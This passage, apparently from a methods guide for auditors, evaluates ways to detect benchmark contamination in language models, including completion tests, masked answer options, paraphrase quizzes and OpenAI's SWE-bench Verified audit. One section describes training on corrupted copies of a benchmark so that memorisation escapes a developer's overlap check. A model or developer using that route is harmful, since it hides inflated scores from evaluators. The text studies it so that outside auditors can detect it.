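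Golchin and Surdeanu judge a whole split from ten random items, using either of two rules. Under the first, they flag the split if the replies to the guided instruction overlap with the true text significantly more than the replies to the general one. Under the second, they show GPT-4 some examples of human judgements and flag the split if GPT-4 finds at least one exact match or two near-exact ones among the guided replies alone.

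They tried both rules on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 14 splits each. The second rule agreed with human experts on 13 splits for GPT-3.5 and all 14 for GPT-4. The first, which uses ROUGE-L, agreed on 7 and 13 respectively. But the experts were judging the same kind of completions and applying the same one-or-two-match rule, so their agreement with GPT-4's judgements shows that GPT-4 can replace human readers, but is little evidence of whether the splits were in the training data. A better check was to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets. The fine-tuned model reproduced at least one item from each exactly, so the method can detect a known leak, although this does not show how often it gives false positives.

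Golchin and Surdeanu seem to overstate their case when they argue that only contamination can explain a better overlap under the guided instruction. Many WNLI items replace the pronoun in the first text with the noun it may refer to, and a model could know this from papers about the dataset. It could then turn "It waited at the top" into "The cat waited at the top" without having seen the item. The guided instruction also asks for an exact match, which the general instruction does not. An auditor can test for both effects by sending newly written control items under the benchmark's name. If the name improves those completions too, the model is getting the benchmark's style from the name.

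### The Qwen2.5 result

The best-known finding from a completion test concerns Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. Several research groups had reported that reinforcement learning improved these models on mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the models had memorised the benchmarks. They gave base models part of each question as raw text and decoded greedily. The table shows the percentage of completions that exactly matched the rest of the question, for each prefix length.

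| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: 40% / 60% / 80% | Llama 3.1 8B: 40% / 60% / 80% |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 39.2 / 54.6 / 65.8 | 0.6 / 3.8 / 17.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 / 20.0 / 56.7 | 0 / 0 / 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 / 0 / 16.7 | 0 / 0 / 10.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 / 0 / 5.0 | 0 / 0 / 5.0 |

Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for more than half of MATH-500 and for none of the problems in the two newer sets. Llama, a Meta model of about the same size, did so for 3.8% of MATH-500. Guessing is an unlikely explanation. For example, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B continued with the benchmark's question about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, then solved it correctly. Llama wrote a different question, about divisors, from the same opening.

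Wu and colleagues also counted correct answers to the incomplete questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and the Llama base model 2.4%. This comparison is less convincing, because the Llama base model answered only 1.6% correctly even with the full questions. Llama's chat version answered 43.6% correctly with the full questions and 15.0% with the first 60%. A model can evidently get some answers right without the whole question, so an auditor using this measure needs a comparison model that can do the mathematics.

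The completion results at 40% and 60% are much harder to explain without contamination. At 80%, however, both models completed some questions newer than themselves, which suggests that a long prefix often makes the ending predictable.

### How much text is left

Anand measured this problem on seven smaller open models: two Qwen2.5 models, two Qwen3 models, Olmo 3, and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output). He flagged a MATH-500 problem when the completion's ROUGE-L score was at least 0.75. The table gives the share of problems flagged when the models were given the first 60% of the text, grouped by the number of words left to complete.

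| Model | 8 or fewer (178 problems) | 9–14 (162) | 15–24 (105) | 25 or more (55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.5% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 20.2% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 17.4% | 8.0% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.5% | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15.7% | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9.6% | 6.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
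| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 11.8% | 9.3% | 3.8% | 0% |

Depending on the model, between 49% and 73% of all flags came from problems with at most 8 words left. Such problems make up 36% of MATH-500 after a 60% cut and 73% after an 80% cut.

The decline from left to right does not by itself prove that the short matches are false alarms, because a model that remembers a passage imperfectly is more likely to make a mistake in 30 words than in 6. The 5.5% in the last column is also only three of 55 problems. Anand's controls, the 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026, provide better evidence. With a 60% prefix, the ROUGE-L threshold flagged 2.1% of them across the seven models, and 6.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Exact match flagged none with a 40% or 60% prefix.

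With an 80% prefix, the false alarm rate rose to 13.1% for ROUGE-L and 8.6% for exact match. On the 2026 problems alone, which are newer than every model in the experiment, exact match still flagged 6.2%, and each of the seven models had at least one false alarm. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", and an 80% prefix may leave only that request to complete.

The exact-match score of zero at 60% is encouraging but may not carry over to MATH-500. AIME problems are usually longer, so the same cut tends to leave more words for the model to complete. Auditors should match their controls to the benchmark on the length of the missing text, as well as on topic and style.

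Stock phrases explained 21% of the 384 flags, though Anand had predicted at least 30%. He compared each reply with the endings of other problems of similar length, to see whether it scored highly just by imitating the benchmark's usual phrasing. Most of the short endings were predictable from the particular problem, for example because the last words repeated a quantity defined earlier. A filter for phrases like "Express your answer as a common fraction" would therefore not remove most of these flags.

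### Comparing the same item across models

Since the predictability comes from individual problems, Anand used other models' replies to the same problem as a control. He called a flag "specific" if the model's ROUGE-L was at least 0.75 but the median for models from other families was below 0.5. The next table shows how this control changed the share of MATH-500 problems flagged.

| Model and type of flag | 40% prefix | 60% prefix | 80% prefix |
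|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all flags | 13.0% | 22.6% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, specific flags | 9.8% | 11.4% | 12.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, all flags | 2.4% | 8.0% | 18.2% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, specific flags | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

Doubling the prefix length nearly tripled the number of flags for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the extra flags were mostly for endings that other models could also guess. Excluding those endings, the flagged share of the benchmark stayed at about 10–12%, compared with at most 3.4% for any model outside the Qwen2.5 family. This supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion about Qwen2.5, although they tested base models and Anand tested chat versions.

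Shared contamination may have hidden some real recall here. Four of the five models used as outside-family comparisons for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were Qwen3 models or fine-tuned from Qwen models, and Wu and colleagues found signs of contamination in Qwen3 as well. An auditor of a commercial model should choose comparison models from different developers, preferably including one whose training cutoff predates the benchmark's publication.

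### What the completion test misses

A negative result can be weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated, as the distilled models show. DeepSeek built R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that completed 54.6% of MATH-500 exactly in the earlier experiment. The distilled version completed only 2.6% at the same prefix, and 1.6% of the problems had specific flags. Because its weights come from a heavily flagged model, it may well keep some benefit from that model's exposure. Anand calls this only consistent with a false negative, since nobody has measured how much of the benefit survives distillation.

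Post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant, seems to have a similar effect. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B-Base the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 43.6% of the problems exactly, while the post-trained Qwen3-14B completed 7.4%. On 83 problems from the AMC, another school contest, the base model completed 48.2% and the post-trained model completed none. Both models received raw text, so the difference came from the training rather than the prompt. Every model behind a commercial chat interface is post-trained, and the auditor can rarely test the base model.

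Anand also looked for a link between Olmo 3's completions and its training data. No search index exists for its training corpus, so he used the corpus of its predecessor, OLMo 2. He searched it for 15 consecutive words from the middle of each MATH-500 problem and found them for 183 of the 346 problems that were long enough. Most of these copies were in mathematics datasets of a kind that Olmo 3's developers later cleaned. He found the words from 28 problems in a large collection of ordinary web text, and the test flagged Olmo 3 on only one of them. It flagged 16 of the 163 problems whose words he found in neither corpus. The flags therefore did not follow exposure for this model, though the older corpus is an imperfect guide to what Olmo 3 was trained on.

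Anand recommends exact match in place of a ROUGE-L threshold, prefixes of at most 60%, and either a minimum remainder of about 15 words or separate results by length. He also recommends writing new controls in the benchmark's style, comparing with other model families, and treating a negative result as weak evidence. Only 160 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 meet the 15-word minimum after a 60% cut. Cutting at 40% would keep more problems but give the model less text to recognise, and exact matches for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 8.8% to 3.6% with the shorter prefix. The completion test may not be worth running on a benchmark of one-line questions, such as the original ferry item.

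### Completing text that was never in the training data

Even a long exact match does not quite prove that the training data contained that exact text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected the 50-token passages that each model could finish word for word from the first 25 tokens. The 1.6-billion-parameter model could finish 151,598 such passages. They then deleted these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch.

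When Liu and colleagues removed only exact copies, the new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted passages. A much stricter filter, which removed any text sharing five consecutive tokens with a deleted passage, reduced this to about 1%. For every passage they looked up that a model could still complete, they found near-duplicates in the data that had escaped the filter. Most of the passages that models still completed after the strict filter were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers saw no sign that a model had composed a distinctive passage on its own.

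The 40% is not a false-positive rate for the completion test, because Liu and colleagues started with passages that a model had already memorised, which are far more likely than ordinary text to have near-copies elsewhere. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar experiment on OLMo 2 1B, in which many of the passages the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. The implications for an audit depend on the claim being made. If a model completes the 27-word ferry ending because a teacher's website carried a lightly edited copy, then the benchmark or a close variant was in the training data, but the developer may not have trained on the benchmark file.

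Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could create this situation on purpose. They took new texts of about 250 tokens and fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, for example with some of the tokens replaced by random ones. Even when about half the tokens were wrong, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original. A developer could train on a benchmark in this way and still pass a check for long overlaps between the training and test data. An outsider's completion test could then reveal contamination that the developer's own report missed.

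### Guessing a masked answer option

The wrong answers in a multiple-choice benchmark are hard to derive from the question. Deng and colleagues used this in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks* (2023), where they hid one wrong option and asked the model to supply it. On MMLU, ChatGPT reproduced the missing option exactly in 52% of cases and GPT-4 in 57%.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) gives a detailed version of the procedure, run on 513 MMLU questions and six models:

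1. Replace one wrong option with a mask, and show the model the question and the other options.
2. Tell the model which option is correct, so that it does not put the right answer in the gap.
3. Ask for the original text of the masked option.
4. Count an exact match, or a partial match if at least half the words overlap.

The paper assumes that a model that has not seen the benchmark would guess the masked option about 0% of the time. That may be fair for a long, odd distractor but not for a numerical one. If the options in the ferry question were 6, 7, 8 and a masked one, most people would guess 9. Options such as "all of the above" are also easy to guess, and the partial-match rule makes false alarms even more likely.

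The same paper uses a second task, also from Deng and colleagues' protocol, in which the model must restore one long word missing from the question. The paper gives a chance rate of about 0.002%, roughly the probability of drawing the right word at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. But a model does not draw words at random, and almost anyone could complete "A ferry carries 14 cars per crossing. How many ____ does it need for 100 cars?" without having seen it before. Since the paper flags a question if the model succeeds at either task, its count of contaminated questions could be much too high.

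Including extra metadata about an item in the prompt can also raise the success rate. *Benchmark Probing*, a workshop paper on the same method, reports an increase from 22.3% to 42.2% for Claude Instant and from 17.5% to 29.5% for GPT-4. The metadata may have helped the models recall the item, but it may also have made the option easier to work out, so the controls should include equally informative metadata.

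*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) has the most recent results, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model was given the question and only the options before the masked one. All three correctly guessed far fewer masked options in newly generated question sets than in three existing benchmarks. The new sets work as negative controls, and the gap shows that this kind of test can still distinguish between datasets on commercial chat models. However, wrong answers written by a language model may be less predictable than those in the older benchmarks, which would produce the same gap. Matched questions written by people would be a better control.

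### Picking the original from paraphrases

A model that cannot recite a passage may still recognise it. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) gives the model five options: the original item, three versions in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, and "none of the provided options". For example, where a news summary has a hotel chain "investing" £35m and "revamping" two hotels, an altered version has it "spending" the money and "renovating" them. All the versions have the same meaning, so a model that keeps choosing the original may be remembering its wording.

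To test the quiz, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets published in 2023. When all 100 quiz items came from the fine-tuning data, the models picked the original in 70% to 87% of cases. In their completion test, the models reproduced at most 1 of the same 100 items. At that rate, a completion test on ten items, the sample size in their previous paper, would miss the known leak about 90% of the time.

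When half the quiz items were in the fine-tuning data, the quiz's contamination estimates were 47% to 49%, close to the true 50%, but it was less accurate on individual items. For GPT-3.5 on AuTexTification, a dataset for detecting machine-written text, the published precision and recall imply that the quiz missed 15 of the 50 seen items and wrongly flagged 13 of the 50 unseen ones. The overall estimate was close because these errors nearly cancelled out. Across both models and both datasets, the same calculation gives a false-positive rate of 10% to 26% for single items. When none of the quiz items had been in the fine-tuning data, the quiz flagged only 2% to 5% of them.

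In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to books. They showed a model a passage and three paraphrases by Claude 2.0 and asked which was the original. They then compared the model's accuracy on older books they suspected were in the training data with its accuracy on books from 2023 or later. On the older books, ChatGPT chose correctly 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 73%, where guessing would give 25%.

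These figures are averages over many passages, and evidence about any one passage is weaker. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) applied DE-COP to 600 separate book passages with GPT-3.5 and got identification scores of only about 58 to 63 out of 100. This fits the pattern in the controlled quiz. Recognition can show that a model is familiar with a collection, but it is weak evidence that the developer trained on one particular question.

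### Correcting for position

Language models often prefer certain answer letters regardless of what the options contain. A model that always chooses A scores 100% if the original is always at A and 0% if it is always at B, whether or not it has memorised the benchmark.

Duarte and colleagues solve this by asking about each passage in all 24 possible orders of the four options. The original is at A in six of them, so a model that always chooses A scores 25%, the same as guessing. This takes 24 requests per passage, or 12,000 for a benchmark of 500 items. An auditor who can make fewer requests could place the original in each of the four positions once. That takes four requests per passage, and a model that always chooses A would still score 25%.

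Golchin and Surdeanu first measure the bias and then work around it. Their example uses 100 training items from AG News, a collection of short news texts:

1. They gave GPT-4 a quiz with four altered versions and no original. It chose A 29 times, "none" 71 times, and B, C and D never.
2. They treated a position as safe if the model chose it fewer than 20 times out of 100. Here these were B, C and D.
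3. They put the original in each safe position in turn. GPT-4 chose it 88 times at B, 80 times at C and 75 times at D.
4. They reported the highest result, 88%, as the maximum level of contamination.
5. For the minimum, they corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa, (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀). Here p₁ is the share of choices for that position with the original there, and p₀ is the share without it. At B, p₀ is 0, so the minimum is also 88%.

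The correction matters more when the model sometimes chooses the position even without the original. For GPT-3.5 on IMDB film reviews, the reported range was 46% to 55%. This implies that the model chose the position 16% of the time without the original, since (0.55 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16) = 0.46.

Golchin and Surdeanu take the highest result to avoid underestimating contamination. But choosing the best of three positions also favours lucky results, just as reporting the best of several prompts would. For results of 88, 80 and 75, the maximum is 88 and the average is 81. Averaging over all positions, as in DE-COP, is safer for an auditor. An auditor who uses the maximum should calculate it the same way for the controls.

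### When the paraphraser's style gives the answer away

Balanced positions do not help if the original looks different from the other options. In most of these quizzes, a person wrote the original and a language model wrote the alternatives. A model might rewrite the ferry question as "A ferry transports 14 vehicles during each voyage. How many voyages are required in order to transport 100 vehicles?" Someone who had never read the plain original could easily pick it out from three options in that style.

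The risk is greater when a model has to recognise its own paraphrases. When Duarte and colleagues tested Claude 2.1 on the same benchmark, the AUC for separating suspect books from new ones was 0.948 with alternatives written by Claude 2.0 and 0.884 with alternatives written by ChatGPT. This also casts some doubt on GPT-4's high scores in the Data Contamination Quiz, such as 91% on AG News test items and 95% on XSum, another news dataset, because GPT-4 itself wrote the alternatives.

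As a check, Golchin and Surdeanu replaced one altered version with a new one, and GPT-4 did not start choosing the new version. But GPT-4 had written that version too, so the check could not show whether GPT-4 tends to choose human wording. The low false-alarm rates on unseen items are more reassuring, although they come from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

A baseline from unseen texts removes a style clue if the clue is equally strong in both groups, but it may not be. When a paraphraser turns a nineteenth-century passage into modern English, the original stands out more than a passage from a 2023 novel would. To look into this, Duarte and colleagues asked ten people to take the test. The ten averaged 34%, a little above guessing, and did better on the recent books than on the old ones. So the older originals were not more obvious to the participants, though some of them were not native English speakers,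 and a language model may notice differences that people do not.

In a benchmark audit, the paraphrasing model should come from a different developer than the tested model, and it should prepare both the alternatives and the controls. The auditor can also give the quiz to an older model whose training ended before the benchmark existed. If that model picks the originals much more often than chance, it must be responding to style, and the paraphrases need revision.

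### What chat formatting changes

Most of the error rates for the completion test come from open models that received a bare fragment of text. A commercial API instead wraps every prompt in a chat template, the hidden markers that separate the user's message from the assistant's reply. This encourages the model to respond to a fragment rather than continue it, as Lau and colleagues found with two Claude models.

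Wu and colleagues measured how the template affects answers to incomplete questions, though not how it affects completion itself. Given 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly without the official template and 20.2% with it. Accuracy on full questions also fell, from 72.2% to 50.6%, so part of this drop is unrelated to memory. The chat version was trained with the template, and its accuracy on the incomplete questions fell only from 31.8% to 24.4%.

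An explicit instruction to continue the text recovers some completions, as does prefill where the provider still accepts it, but the yield can remain very low. When Duarte and colleagues gave chat models the first 32 tokens of passages from well-known older books, ChatGPT completed 1.4% of the passages and Claude 2.1 completed 8.0% closely enough to meet their similarity threshold. Neither model completed any passages from the recent books. A few long matches can therefore be informative if the controls produce none and the auditor does not count refusals as evidence for or against contamination.

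Recognition tests and masked options suit a chat interface better because the model has a question to answer and the reply is short. The Data Contamination Quiz limited replies to one token at temperature 0, but those settings no longer work on every model. On Claude Fable 5.2, a one-token limit could leave no visible answer, and users have to omit the temperature setting. The auditor then has to allow a longer reply, extract the answer letter, and repeat each question several times.

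Reasoning that cannot be turned off may also make false alarms more common, because a model that reasons before answering is more likely to notice that one option reads like human writing, that a masked number completes a sequence, or that a question can end in only one way. The false-alarm rates in the older studies come from models that answered immediately, so an auditor of a current model should measure those rates again with reasoning set as low as the provider permits.

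## Checking for details that only the benchmark or its solution contains

A reply can point to contamination without reproducing any of a benchmark's sentences, but it must contain a detail that the auditor can check, that was not in the prompt, and that the model could not easily have worked out. Suppose an auditor asks a model to describe item 41 of "Arithmetic set B", the invented source of the ferry question. If the model mentions a ferry that carries 14 cars, it almost certainly learned that somewhere. If she supplies the question and the model answers 8, she learns nothing about its training data, because 8 follows from the question.

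Coding benchmarks suit this kind of test because a reference solution contains many small choices, such as file names, function names and comments. Most of the published work uses SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories on GitHub. Each task pairs an issue (a report of a bug or missing feature) with the pull request (a proposed code change) that resolved it. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. The human-written change from the pull request is called the gold patch. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024, after software engineers checked 1,699 tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests.

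### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known audit of this kind appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on every task:

1. GPT-5 acted as the questioner. It received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests.
2. It questioned each model for up to 15 turns. It could change the system prompt, the user prompt and the prefill, and adapt to earlier replies.
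3. After each turn, a judge model graded how much new task-specific information the reply contained, and labelled the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong".
4. For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.
5. People reviewed the strong cases that OpenAI went on to publish.

The leak check is necessary because GPT-5 had access to the answer, and its questions could reveal parts of it. For example, GPT-5 prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to quote the comment directly above a certain conditional, which revealed that the code had a conditional with a comment above it.

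OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training, and published one transcript for each.

Gemini 3 Flash had the least help, because GPT-5's prompt contained only the ID django__django-11099 and a request for the task text and the gold patch. (Django is a framework for building websites.) Gemini's reply described a username validator that allows trailing newlines, and a fix that replaces `$` with `\Z` at the end of a text-matching pattern in two classes. The bug, the file, the line numbers in the patch header and both changed lines were correct. The title was slightly wrong, with "allows trailing newlines" instead of the benchmark's "allows trailing newline in usernames".

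GPT-5.2 received the ID django__django-11451 and part of the description, including the words "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It named the right file and method and wrote the two lines that the gold patch adds, `if username is None or password is None:` and `return`. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines before a step that looks for the username under other field names, and the real fix puts them after it. GPT-5.2's version would therefore reject a login that supplies, say, an email address in a custom field.

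Claude Opus 4.5 received the task's ID and a one-sentence summary of an issue in Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the file and the function, and quoted a two-line comment and four lines of code word for word. The gold patch deletes all six lines, so they were in Astropy's public code before the fix, and the benchmark supplies that code to every model that attempts the task. The reply shows that Claude knew the repository very well, and it looks like the most impressive feat of memory of the three. But it provides little evidence about whether Claude had seen the solution, since the prompt had already mentioned that the fix stopped an automatic conversion.

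### What the audit does not report

OpenAI doesn't report what share of tasks produced strong cases for any model, so it could be 2% or 60%. With 500 tasks and up to 15 turns each, OpenAI had as many as 7,500 replies per model to choose an example from. It also reports no negative controls, such as issues newer than the models or invented task IDs. Without them, nobody can tell how often the judges would label a lucky guess "strong".

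OpenAI compares these results only with SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer tasks. It found cases there too, but describes them as "significantly rarer and less egregious", and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. This suggests that the procedure does not flag everything, though OpenAI gives no numbers here either.

SWE-bench Pro is also a poor stand-in for unseen material. *AgentSeal*, an audit posted on the Hugging Face forum, found about 75% of the gold patches for its 731 public tasks in the current public versions of the repositories. The patches are therefore available to train on, though a model may not have done so. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The problems were faulty tests and descriptions,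 so the withdrawal does not affect the contamination comparison.

Anyone repeating the audit on current models will have fewer ways to prompt them. Two of the three published transcripts used prefill, which Claude Fable 5.2 does not accept. OpenAI also excluded reasoning models when it chose its three targets, so the error rates may differ for models that always reason before they answer.

### Grading one reply detail by detail

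A label such as "strong" doesn't show how much each detail contributes. It is more informative to estimate how likely a model would be to produce each detail if it knew Django well but had never seen the fix. The table gives these estimates for the GPT-5.2 reply. The percentages are rough guesses for illustration, and each assumes that the details above it are already right.

| Detail in the reply | Why a model might guess it | Chance without having seen the fix |
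|---|---|---|
| The method is `ModelBackend.authenticate()` | The hint mentions a username and a database query, which suggests the login code | 60% |
| The file is `django/contrib/auth/backends.py` | Anyone who knows the method probably knows its file | 95% |
| The fix returns early if there is no username | The hint nearly says so | 90% |
| The same check covers a missing password | The hint does not mention passwords, but the method takes both | 30% |
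| The exact wording of the check | Python offers few natural ways to write it | 80% |
| The position of the check | Wrong in the reply | No credit |

Multiplying the five percentages gives 0.12, so about one model in eight would produce the same reply without having seen the fix. If GPT-5 made 15 independent attempts, the chance of at least one such reply would be 1 − 0.88¹⁵, or about 85%. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the reply is still weaker evidence of contamination than it looks.

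The product depends mostly on the probability assigned to the password check. If only 2% of models would add the check unprompted, the product falls from 12% to 0.8%. An auditor can estimate such probabilities by asking the same kinds of question about recent Django fixes that the model cannot have seen, and counting how often it gets the method, the file and the less obvious conditions right.

The Gemini reply is much stronger evidence of contamination under this kind of grading. A model given only a task number must first identify the right bug, and Django's task numbers in the benchmark go above 14,000.

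### A recall study with people asking the questions

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, report the rates that OpenAI left out. Their study used human experts as the questioners and limited the hints to the issue's own text:

1. The experts split each issue in SWE-bench Verified into pieces of information and ordered them from broad to specific.
2. The model first saw the task's ID and a few pieces. It had no access to the repository, the gold patch or the tests.
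3. After each round, the experts looked in the reply for correct task-specific content that was not yet in the prompt.
4. They then either revealed more of the issue or stopped and asked for more concrete details.

Chen and colleagues sorted the results into four grades: no valid recall, recall of the affected files or symbols (such as function and class names), recall of the logic of the repair, and recall of the patch or tests. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed what they call clear evidence of leakage, and more than 18% showed recall of the patch or tests.

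The 18% is the more interesting figure because it amounts to at least 90 tasks per model. The 65% also includes the two weaker grades, and an experienced programmer could often name the affected file or the logic of the repair from a good bug report. The later rounds make this easier by revealing more of the report. Some reports even contain the complete fix. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis in which Aleithan and colleagues found it in the issue text in 32.67% of 251 cases.

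Like OpenAI, Chen and colleagues report no controls for this study. Elsewhere in the paper, they use 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release to check their main method, which tests models on rewritten repositories. Running the recall study on those tasks also would have shown how much of the 65% was guesswork.

### Naming the file that needs changing

Another experiment gives some idea of that missing baseline. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models only a repository's name and the text of an issue, and asked them for the path of the file to change. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file in the gold patch.

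They ran the test on SWE-bench Verified and several comparison sets. Because 27% of the Verified issues already contained path information, they also calculated accuracy on the rest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two models. Figures after the slash cover only issues that give no path.

| Issues | Number | OpenAI o3: all / no path given | Claude Opus 4: all / no path given |
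|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76 / 70 | 73 / 66 |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 69 / 63 | 71 / 65 |
| Recent issues from the same repositories | 217 | 59 / 50 | 56 / 47 |
| Issues from seven other popular Python repositories | 245 | 55 / 47 | 56 / 42 |

Even on recent issues that gave no file path, o3 named a correct file half the time. Naming the right file is therefore weak evidence of contamination on any single task, and many of the cases that the previous study put in its lowest recall grade could be guesses.

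The 20-point gap between the Verified tasks and the recent issues is too large to be chance. Memorisation of particular tasks may explain it, as Liang and colleagues suggest, but the sets also differ in other ways. OpenAI's engineers had selected the Verified tasks for clear descriptions, which make the file easier to identify. Repositories also change over time, so a model that learned an older version of the files will do worse on newer issues. The recent issues are also imperfect negative controls, because Liang and colleagues chose most of them to be newer than SWE-bench and did not match them to each model's training cutoff.

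The comparison within SWE-bench is even less convincing. The paper states that every model did best on Verified and second best on the other SWE-bench tasks, but its chart shows the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scoring 62% on Verified and 66% on the others. When issues that gave a path were excluded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did slightly worse on Verified, at 50% against 51%.

### Knowing the repository or knowing the benchmark

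SWE-bench's issues and fixes were public on GitHub before the benchmark existed. A model can therefore reproduce a fix without having been trained on SWE-bench itself, so the auditor has to check where else each detail appears.

| Detail that the model recalls | Where else it could have seen it | What the detail can support |
|---|---|---|
| Code from before the fix | Any old copy of the repository | The model trained on the repository |
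| Code from after the fix | Later versions, documentation, release notes | The solution was in the training data |
| The bug that belongs to a task ID | GitHub, since the ID contains the pull request's number | The pull request, or a page about it, was in the training data |
| A choice made by the benchmark's authors | Copies and discussions of the benchmark | The benchmark, or text based on it, was in the training data |

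The Claude reply about Astropy belongs in the top row. The Gemini reply fits the third, because a model could in principle have learned about pull request 11099 from GitHub alone.

Only a few details are unique to SWE-bench. For example, the pull request behind sympy__sympy-18199, a task about a mathematics library, fixed three issues, but the benchmark's description covers only one. If a model given only the task ID described that issue and left out the other two, this would be only slight evidence that it had seen the benchmark, since it might have picked one of the three at random. The same result on 20 such tasks would be hard to explain by chance.

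Liang and colleagues tried another way to separate knowledge of the repository from knowledge of the fix. They removed the functions that the gold patch changes, gave the model the issue and the rest of the file, and asked it to write the missing functions. They then measured the share of the model's five-token sequences that also appeared in the fixed version, and subtracted the share that appeared in the buggy version. A model that has memorized only the old code should produce code closer to the buggy version.

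The Claude models' functions were a few percentage points closer to the fixed version on SWE-bench Verified, while most models' functions were closer to the buggy version on the recent issues. This pattern is consistent with the models having memorized the older fixes, but the differences are small, and a model that only understood the issue would also write something closer to the fix.

Where a model learned the solution matters less for a claim that its scores are inflated, because learning it from Django's documentation gives much the same advantage as learning it from the benchmark file.

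### Clues in visible reasoning

This kind of knowledge was OpenAI's first sign of contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible because their tests required things that the descriptions did not mention. In django__django-14725, the tests require a new `edit_only` parameter, which the description does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", which refers to versions of Django.

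The parameter's name is specific, correct and hard to derive from the task, and the model needed it to pass. This makes it better evidence of an inflated score than any of the three transcripts. But the model likely learned the name from Django's release notes, as OpenAI suggests, so knowing it does not show that GPT-5.2 had seen the benchmark. OpenAI also writes that the model correctly placed the parameter in version 4.1, but its reasoning left open whether it was 4.1 or 4.2.

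A hint in the model's reasoning that a bug has already been fixed is much weaker evidence of contamination. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, describes an agent working on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, but the test machine had a version of jq newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and began to search for the solution. An auditor who saw only that conclusion might think the agent had learned about the fix from its training data.

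She should therefore search the prompt, the supplied code and the output of every command for the detail before she counts it as evidence of contamination. Many auditors won't find such a detail in the first place, because a provider may return only a summary of the reasoning, as Anthropic does for Claude Fable 5.2. A summary could easily leave out a passing remark like the one about `edit_only`, so finding nothing in it is very weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the benchmark.

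### Comparing submitted solutions with the gold patch

An auditor can also look for memorised details in the solutions a model submits during an ordinary benchmark run. This needs no special prompts, so the auditor cannot leak the answer in a question. But a small bug may have only one sensible fix, in which case any competent programmer would write something close to the gold patch.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DDBench*, show how much this matters. Their benchmark contains 60 old bugs from 13 distributed systems (programs that run across several machines), all with public fixes. They compared 204 successful patches from ten models with the original fixes. Of these, 44 shared no line with the original, and 5 more could not be fully analysed. The remaining 155 break down as follows:

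| Relation to the original fix | Patches |
|---|---|
| Contains the whole original fix | 5 |
| Equivalent in logic but not identical | 38 |
| Contains only part of the original fix and nothing else | 10 |
| Partial overlap | 90 |
| No structural overlap | 12 |

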